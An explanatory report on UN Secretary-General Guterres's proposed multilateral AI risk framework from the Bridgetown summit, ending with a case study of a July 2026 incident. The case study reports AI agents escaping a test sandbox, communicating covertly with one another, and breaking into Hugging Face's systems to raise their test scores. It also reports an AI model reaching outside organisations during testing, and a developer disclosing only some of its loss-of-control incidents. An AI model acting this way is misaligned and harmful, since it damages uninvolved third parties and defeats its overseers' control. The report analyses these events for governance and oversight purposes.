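# The multilateral AI risk framework that Guterres proposed at the Bridgetown summit

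## What a UN Secretary-General can ask for, and why AI risk was on the agenda in 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the world's governments on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to agree within a year on a common framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He wanted it to include every country and have "independent and credible oversight", according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He could only ask, because the UN's member states will decide whether to create the framework. Much of what it would govern also happens inside a handful of companies.

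### Frontier models and evaluations

Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question, whereas older AI programs did a single job, such as recognising faces. The capabilities of frontier models also keep growing. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

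Few organisations can build such a model. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, which takes capital, electricity and experienced researchers. Most of the companies that have all of these are in the United States (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI) and China. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, has pointed out that although models may come from a couple of places, "the risk can travel anywhere" (quoted in Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

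The mismatch matters because much depends on choices developers make in private. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a model to mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. A government in the Caribbean or West Africa has no part in those choices, though its hospitals and banks may bear the consequences.

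Such a test is usually called an evaluation. It is a structured check of what a model can do and how it behaves, made to judge its risks. An evaluator might check whether the model can break into a computer network without help, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. In an early case in 2023, OpenAI gave an outside team, ARC Evals, access to GPT-4 before its release so that the team could look for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals later became the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic did the same with two versions of Claude. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the team found no dangerous capabilities in the versions it tested.

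That result was reassuring only about those versions, and the developers had decided who got access. The paper also discusses the harder problem of what developers should do when an evaluation finds something dangerous. It proposes that all frontier developers should then pause certain research and development together. In 2023 this was a thought experiment for specialists, but by 2026 the heads of the companies were discussing something close to it in public.

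### Who decides at the United Nations

The UN's member states make its decisions. All 193 have one vote each in the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, budgetary questions and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and most other matters need a simple majority. But delegations usually negotiate a text informally and then adopt it by consensus instead of voting, which gives any state willing to break the consensus some influence over the wording.

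Assembly resolutions do not bind states, while Security Council resolutions can, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that campaigns for the UN. It adds that Assembly resolutions can still carry the weight of world opinion and spur governments to act, as with the Sustainable Development Goals. Most frontier AI models come from the United States and China, and the Council cannot impose rules on either country without its consent because both are permanent members with a veto.

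*Chapter XV* of the UN Charter sets out the Secretary-General's powers in five short articles. The Secretary-General is the organisation's "chief administrative officer", carries out any functions the General Assembly and the Councils entrust to him, and reports to the Assembly every year. Article 99 adds the political power to bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. Article 100 forbids him to take instructions from any government. None of the articles allows him to make rules or to oblige a state or company to do anything.

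Much of the Secretary-General's influence developed outside the UN Charter. *Resolving the Contradictions of the Office* (Chesterman, 2006) describes how successive Secretaries-General came to reach a global audience through speeches, reports, and the expert commissions, panels and special representatives they appointed. It also stresses that the Charter leaves the Secretary-General a servant of the UN's political organs. Both roles are evident in how AI came onto the UN's agenda.

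In 2017, his first year in office, Guterres warned the General Assembly that AI could affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to a United Nations timeline. In 2023 he set up an advisory body of outside experts, which called for global governance of AI. Going further required member states, which in 2024 adopted the Global Digital Compact. The compact mandated two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) assesses evidence and does not regulate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a recurring meeting open to all member states, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

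It took nearly three years to get from a group of advisers to a first two-day meeting, and neither new body has authority over developers. Guterres's request at Bridgetown covers more sensitive matters and allows twelve months.

### Treaties, non-binding instruments and technical standards

If governments do agree on something, its legal form will determine how much it can require of them. A treaty, such as the UN Charter, binds the states that join it, usually after their parliaments or governments have ratified it. A state that breaks a treaty breaks international law, even if nobody can force it to comply. Treaties tend to take a long time because governments read each line as a future obligation.

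A non-binding instrument is a text that states agree to follow without a legal duty to do so. Such texts are quicker to negotiate than binding ones and easier to ignore, but they can still produce concrete results. World leaders adopted one, the Pact for the Future, in September 2024. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, described it as having 56 "actions" on subjects across the UN's work. The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, led to the creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

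Experts in a standards organisation write a technical standard to set out how to do or measure something, so that people in different places do it the same way. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, lists what an organisation should have in place to manage its AI systems, such as assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and records. Auditors can certify a company against it. Companies adopt it by choice, unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. Standards are appealing for AI safety because two evaluations are hard to compare if the evaluators used different methods. However, a testing standard does not settle who gets to run the test or what happens when a model fails.

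### How AI risk rose in 2026

A surprising amount of the pressure on governments in 2026 came from the AI companies themselves. In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work. In late July, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk* traces these events up to 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

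Four days later, Amodei (2026) made the longest and most detailed appeal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a loop that could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems. Amodei wrote that he personally worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

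Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one as early as 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would now allow real progress on safety.

Amodei proposed three steps, though he said their order was not strict. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The plan starts with American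 companies and is meant to preserve the American lead, which makes it quite different from a framework that 193 states write together.

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within a day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, replying that each company has to make sure its own technology is safe, and AFP counts Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the same side. US President Donald Trump also disagreed. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

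The agreement among rivals is easy to overstate. A social media post does not bind a company to act, and a company may sincerely want a slower race but refuse to slow down alone. Critics have also long suspected AI companies of exaggerating dangers to win rules that suit them, an accusation Amodei himself mentions. But the appeals did change the question for governments, because if the companies could not slow down alone, someone else had to organise a slowdown.

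Guterres took up that point on 16 September, at a press conference before the Assembly's high-level week, when heads of state and government speak in New York. He gave nearly half of his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), and named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He said the world could not ignore warnings from the people building the technology, but he did not accept their remedy as it stood. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem.

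A pause that lacks any of those qualities can fail. If one company stops alone, its competitors overtake it. If outsiders cannot check a pause, rivals will suspect cheating and carry on. If a pause holds in only one country, the work moves to another. Amodei's outside evaluators would help with checking, but a company that invites evaluators in can also choose them, and a foreign government would have to take their word. Guterres concluded that governments must protect their own citizens and coordinate globally. He wanted them to work out when increasingly powerful systems call for stronger safeguards, which is already close to what he asked for in Bridgetown.

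On 22 September Guterres used his last address to the Assembly to urge leaders to regulate AI, as Slodkowski (2026) reported for Reuters. Gill counted 135 leaders who voiced concerns about AI during the high-level week, against three in 2017, and said that the Bridgetown summit built on that momentum, as did a call from Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. The count measures attention rather than agreement, since it would include both a leader who fears losing jobs to AI and one who fears being left without it, and they may want opposite things from a framework.

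Guterres will not be in office to reconcile them. His term ends on 31 December 2026, almost eleven months before his deadline for the framework, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. A tenth secret straw poll failed on 30 November, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline nears* (2026), and some diplomats expect a caretaker from among the UN's senior officials. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) reported that an extension of Guterres's term was another possibility in November. Guterres has said he will advise his successor that controlling AI is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world", but the successor can set other priorities. A General Assembly resolution would let the request outlast his term, but only member states can pass one.

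There is also no worldwide agreement on the safety of frontier models for them to extend. Nothing binding governs AI globally, according to the *AI Reports Observatory*, a guide to the main policy documents from Lebanon's Hariri Foundation; the strongest worldwide texts are Assembly resolutions and a recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. There is one binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, but the treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no tests or capability limits for frontier models.

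Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported that more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts asked governments in September 2025 to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. Many have little practice in negotiating one. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report that found 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one.

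## What Guterres asked for at Bridgetown

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety lasted one day, and governments did not have to negotiate anything there. Guterres hosted it with Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, an island state of fewer than 300,000 people with no frontier AI developers. Global Issues reported on 20 November that the UN expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, members of the Scientific Panel and the heads of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, academia and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (谭, 2026). People could attend in person or online, which may explain the difference.

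The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN also expected Chinese experts to attend. This is modest representation for the two countries that matter most here, especially since experts can take part without speaking for their government. Neither AFP nor Xinhua reported that either country had endorsed the proposal.

The organisers gave one of the roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, since developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. They left military uses of AI off the agenda, but Guterres brought up weapons anyway. In a public conversation with Mottley, he called it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill, and warned that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

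The organisers also planned for calls to action and pledges rather than a negotiated text, which delegations would have bargained over line by line and adopted together. This avoided a fight over wording, but it also means that no government accepted the framework just by attending.

Two of the video messages show how much the participants disagreed. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted to make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security that governments and AI developers had signed two weeks earlier. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but said it also needed to spread faster, especially in the global South.

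### Four descriptions of the same request

Guterres and his envoy Gill described the proposal in at least four ways within five days. The last description came in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

| Occasion | Wording | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
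| Gill's briefing, 20 November (Global Issues) | "not a treaty", "not regulation", but something countries can use to build national AI safety infrastructure | Take from it whatever helps at home |
| Bridgetown, 23 November (AFP) | "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight | Agree on a finished framework by late November 2027 |
| Remarks to reporters, 23 November (allAfrica) | "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework | Attend a first meeting |
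| Security Council, 24 November (Xinhua) | "working toward" a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight | Keep the aim in view, with no date |

None of these creates a legal duty, but a government that took them up would be making very different promises. Anyone can check in November 2027 whether states have developed a framework, but states can keep a promise to begin discussions by holding a single meeting, even if they never finish the discussions.

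The two statements from 23 November are compatible, since states that want to finish within a year have to start soon. It is less clear how much Guterres emphasised the deadline. AFP reports it as part of his address to the summit, whereas Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) seems to place it in his remarks to reporters afterwards. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises the speech as the UN published it, mentions no deadline. A government that dislikes the date can therefore cite the softer wording and still say it supports him.

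On Gill's account, states would do the work themselves, writing common guidance together and then each using it to build their own testing teams, laws and emergency plans. That fits with Guterres's view that no single model suits every country, and it probably makes the proposal easier to accept for governments that reject international regulation of AI. But Guterres has repeatedly asked for a framework with independent oversight, and countries can use shared guidance without anyone checking on them. He might mean that every country should have its own independent overseer, built to a common pattern, which could fit Gill's description quite well. He might also mean one international body that examines developers wherever they are, which would need powers that states rarely hand over in a text that is neither a treaty nor regulation.

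In the Security Council, Guterres sounded closer to the second. He said that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems, and he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Laws in those fields give regulators the power to ground an aircraft or take a drug off the market. If the framework is not regulation, that kind of accountability would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from national laws that draw on the framework.

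In the same speech, he renewed his call for states to negotiate a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He did not ask for a treaty on frontier models, which suggests that Gill's phrase "not a treaty" was deliberate.

According to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a reporter in Bridgetown described "a framework that doesn't exist yet and that is not binding" and asked both hosts whether small states needed enforceable rules as well. Guterres replied by citing COP31, the UN climate conference that had collapsed in Turkey the day before, and blamed the fossil fuel industry for pressing governments not to act. The comparison somewhat weakens his own proposal, since AI companies can press governments too, and a framework that states adopt by consensus gives them many governments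 to lobby. Mottley answered that AI left to act on its own would threaten national security, and she mentioned the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries that Barbados chairs.

Despite the similar name, Guterres's proposal is separate from the *AI Risk Management Framework* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST is a government agency that develops measurement methods and standards. Its framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and a company can adopt it on its own. Guterres wants a framework that governments agree on among themselves.

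### The six parts

Guterres told reporters in Bridgetown that the world needs "a common foundation for AI safety". As allAfrica reports, he said that this includes six things:

- Shared safety measures. Guterres did not say which ones, so they could range from protecting a model against theft to delaying its release.
- Common approaches to testing. In his speech he also asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology, so that "high risk" in one country's test report means the same in another's.
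- Clear safeguards and standards, which overlap with the shared safety measures.
- Basic transparency requirements. The clearest example he gave that day was openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from each other's failures.
- Evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models by independent bodies.
- Help for countries that could not carry out the other five alone.

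The Security Council speech gives a better idea of how some of these fit together. In it, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, then common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and then "the safeguards those risks demand". This order suggests that the safeguards would depend on what the tests find. A model that proved good at breaking into computer networks would need stricter protection than one that did not. Someone would have to decide what level of ability calls for stronger safeguards. Such a level, fixed in advance, is usually called a capability threshold. In September Guterres wanted governments to work out when a model reaches that point. His November list doesn't include thresholds, though states could add them under safeguards or testing.

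The fifth part combines evaluation and oversight, which need different kinds of access. Evaluators can test a finished model in a few weeks if the developer lets them use it. Overseers check the developer, so they may need internal records, interviews with staff and knowledge of unreleased models. The word "independent" raises another problem in a framework between states, because a body can be independent of the company it checks and still answer to the government of the country where that company pays taxes. Foreign governments may trust such a body only slightly more than the company's own staff.

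Guterres seems to have known that six parts are a lot to settle in one year. According to AFP, he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. That list omits support for poorer countries, though AFP may have shortened what he said. If he did mean to leave that support for later, most of the UN's members would have to negotiate for a while before reaching the part that helps them directly.

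Common testing could still help countries that only buy AI. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes Guterres telling the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, that "safety travels with the technology" once countries test systems and measure risk in the same way and settle who is responsible. Suppose a hospital in Ghana wants to use a model from California. If both countries recognise the same test, Ghana's health ministry can use the existing results and check only what is particular to its own hospitals, such as whether the model understands Twi. Without a common test, it has to repeat the work or rely on the seller. None of the six parts covers responsibility, however, which leaves open who pays when a model that passed the test still does harm.

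### "Globally inclusive" and "principles-based"

Guterres seems to use "globally inclusive" to mean at least that every state should help write the framework, including those with no AI industry. In his Bridgetown speech he said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. He also told Mottley that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Part of his reasoning is about consent. In July he spoke of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

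This departs from the usual practice, in which a small group of rich countries writes an AI agreement and invites others to sign later. A small group can move faster and ask for more, because its members already agree on most things. A text open to every state has a better claim to represent the people AI affects, and it includes both the United States and China from the start, though either can then hold out for weaker wording. States would still have unequal influence, because a delegation without an AI specialist will struggle to judge what a proposed testing standard would do.

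"Principles-based" is a regulatory term that contrasts with "rules-based". A principle states the result to achieve, for instance that developers should check a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A rule would name the tests, who may run them and the score that would block release. Principles suit AI in one respect, because a detailed rule from 2027 could be out of date by 2028. They are also much easier for 193 governments to accept.

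The drawback of broad principles is that states can comply in name only. One government could require months of outside testing while another accepts a two-page letter from the company, and both could say that they follow the principle. An overseer would then have little basis for objecting to the second. Independent oversight works best when the overseer has specific requirements to check, so the two things that Guterres asked for in a single sentence are in tension. States could address this by first agreeing on a few broad principles and then having experts write detailed tests and update them every year, but he has not proposed this.

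Guterres also did not list the principles in Bridgetown. The closest match is the four priorities for governing AI that he gave in Geneva in July: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). All but human rights reappear among the framework's six parts. He may have left out human rights only because he was speaking about safety that day, but governments that disagree about surveillance or free speech would find it easier to sign a framework on testing and incidents than one that also covers rights.

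### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The summit also issued its own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which has a different purpose from the framework and a wider audience. Xinhua and 谭 both report that it asks governments, businesses, foundations and financial institutions to put more money into helping the Global South build AI capacity. Neither mentions a sum, a date or a way to check who has paid.

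It is a little unclear whether the framework is part of the Call. Guterres told reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown" for states to begin discussions, which suggests that the request was part of the Call, or at least that Barbados supported it too. Xinhua describes the two separately. The distinction makes little practical difference, because delegations did not negotiate the Call either, and it commits no government to the framework.

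Mottley reported that participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, particularly in the Global South, and shared regional pools of computing power. They had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, presumably the call that the leaders of Norway and Finland had launched in September. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. But the Finnish ministry described the summit's main message much more broadly, as the need to develop AI in a human-centric and well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly, which a government could support while still refusing to allow inspections of AI companies.

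### What he left open

Guterres did not say where states should negotiate. In the Security Council he praised the Global Dialogue for giving every country a voice and the Scientific Panel for giving them all the same evidence, and said that "we must use them to build effective cooperation", but he did not ask for either body to draft a text. Until states choose a forum, no diplomat has the task of writing a first draft. A General Assembly resolution could name the forum, a chair and a timetable.

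He left the legal form almost as open. Gill ruled out a treaty, but a non-binding instrument could be an Assembly resolution, a declaration that willing states sign or a set of technical guidelines. The choice affects who gets a say, because all 193 member states can vote on a resolution, while the governments that draft a declaration can decide its contents among themselves.

He named no overseer either. In Bridgetown he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. He also said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately ..." for a shift of power from states to a few companies. AFP quotes him as adding that they "correspond to the reality of the world in 1945". If he is right on both counts, the organisation with the best claim to oversee AI cannot yet do so, and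 reforming it could easily take more than a year.

Oversight also costs money, because people who can evaluate a frontier model could earn far more working for its developer. The only figure Guterres gave in Bridgetown, $3 billion, is the target for a separate fund he has proposed to build AI capacity in developing countries. He did not say who would pay the overseers. Charging developers a fee would be one option, but it would make the overseers depend on the companies they check.

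Guterres's statements differ on which AI systems the framework would cover. The six parts refer to "advanced AI models" and the Security Council speech to frontier systems, which would mean a few dozen models from a small number of companies. But Guterres also wants countries to be able to test whether AI works safely in local settings, and wants systems to be made safe wherever people develop or use them, as Emirates 24|7's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. That could include a cheap chatbot in a rural clinic, which poses quite different dangers from a model that can attack a power grid. It is also unclear whether the framework would cover military systems. The summit excluded them, but a day later Guterres said that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, and armies can buy the same general-purpose models that civilians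 use.

Finally, Guterres attached no consequences to breaking the framework, though others at the summit suggested some. Macron's condition would shut companies out of markets if they rejected the principles of the Paris Call. Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should owe compensation if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted to make it "a condition of the sale". A government can put a term like that in a contract without waiting for the UN. But Barbados is a very small customer, and a large AI company could decline to sell on those terms unless many other countries asked for them too.

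## What the framework's parts would require, worked through one incident

Guterres described each part of his framework in only a phrase or a sentence, and he did not apply any of them to a real case. One useful test case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, Hugging Face, outside researchers and several authorities have written about it. Nobody has drafted the framework yet, so any view of what it would have changed is analysis and partly guesswork.

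### The break-in and who knew about it

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safety filters to measure their full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, agents escaped the sandbox on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for anything that would raise their test scores, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Much of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

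Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed material including five customer datasets. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first public statement that its models had used four accounts on four other online services. The owners of those accounts had no part in OpenAI's test or say in how it ran.

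| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to the hacking evaluation, and those on call advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
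| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, which it had reported to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, linked it to the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that some early signs could have prompted a faster response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's report says that its own staff noticed first and then informed Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face had caught the intruder before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

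### Investigators and authorities

OpenAI led the investigation, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. It also invited two researchers from METR, the evaluation organisation that had examined GPT-4 in 2023, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had access to more than a thousand unedited records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

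This access was generous by industry standards, but OpenAI set the terms. The researchers looked mostly at a single week in July. They could not review how OpenAI had investigated the incident, what it planned to fix, or the earlier incidents in training, so they could not examine who at the company had known what since May. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general account of the terms. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that, while negotiating the text, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

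Authorities first responded by sending letters. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the model, an error that matters because some of the relevant laws apply only to released models.

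California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. It accused the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. It did not rely on its AI law. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. California wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The same day, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems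 during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI in October. It also questioned Anthropic, whose Claude model had got into three outside organisations during testing. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August, three weeks after the break-in.

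So the authorities that acted had courts or a large market behind them. If the victim had been a small country's bank, that country could have read OpenAI's report but would have found it much harder to make the company answer questions.

### Shared safety measures

A shared safety measure is a precaution that every developer takes wherever it operates, such as watching what a model does during tests. As of late 2026, several partial versions exist. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would handle severe risks and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Company leaders also signed the Paris Call. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. California requires large developers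 to publish their safety frameworks.

A company can easily withdraw a promise it makes alone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies (cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

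The measure most likely to have prevented the break-in is a stop rule. If agents get out of a test environment or take control of part of it, the developer halts all similar tests until someone senior has established how it happened. OpenAI had grounds to apply such a rule in late May and again on 27 June. It halted the tests in early July but resumed them within two days, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

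Better monitoring might also have helped. A developer has to remove a model's safety filters to measure its full hacking ability, but it can still watch what the model does. OpenAI writes that the guardrails it uses in its products, which were not running during the test, would have detected the incident as unsafe. A common rule could require at least as much monitoring for dangerous tests as for public products. Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the German think tank cep, is less confident that monitoring would help. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that spotting misconduct in one record afterwards is much easier than raising a useful alarm while millions of records arrive. If he is right, the stop rule would be more useful, because it relies on signs that people at OpenAI actually saw.

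Both measures slow research. OpenAI said the controls it introduced after the incident came "at the cost of research velocity". As with a pause, few companies would accept the slowdown on their own.

Some safety measures also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company used a freely downloadable model, GLM-5.2, instead. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that limits on what models can do will achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them internationally, and it sees no sign of that. A shared rule on safety filters would need at least an exception for verified defenders.

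### Common approaches to testing

Governments already have a network that works on making evaluations comparable. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, several institutes have run the same tests on the same models, partly to learn how much their methods affect the results. China was not a founding member, and the network has no authority over developers.

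The methods can greatly affect the results. The prompt may tell the model only to attempt a task, or also to check its work and keep trying. The evaluator also chooses the tools, so one model may be able to run code while another can only describe what it would do. Compute budgets differ too, and a larger one lets a model make more attempts or work longer on each. Some institutes test a version without safety filters, while others test the public product.

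In a hypothetical example, two institutes give the same model the same 100 hacking tasks. Without its filters, the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on one try.

| Institute | Model access | Tries per task | Tasks solved (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public version, whose filters block half of the tasks | 1 | About 10 |
| B | Version without filters | 5 | About 67 |

Institute B counts a task as solved if any of the five tries succeeds. The chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of solving the task is about 67%. The gap between the institutes' real results would usually be smaller, because some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries. If states had set a capability threshold at 50 tasks, B's result would require stronger safeguards for the model, but A's would not. Neither institute has made a mistake, since A measured roughly what a casual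 user could do with the product, and B what a patient attacker could do with a stolen copy.

Besides a list of tests, states would therefore have to agree on which result to compare with a threshold. Every institute would also need to report its settings and, ideally, run one standard configuration alongside its own so that others can compare results. I expect B's kind of test would be safer for severe risks, since real attackers can try many times too, but it costs more and needs deeper access. Using identical tests everywhere would be a mistake, because developers could train their models to pass them and every institute would miss the same things.

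In the Hugging Face case, common testing would have changed little. OpenAI was already measuring hacking ability, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora propose in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. That rule would not have covered the model mainly responsible, an internal prototype that OpenAI did not mean to release.

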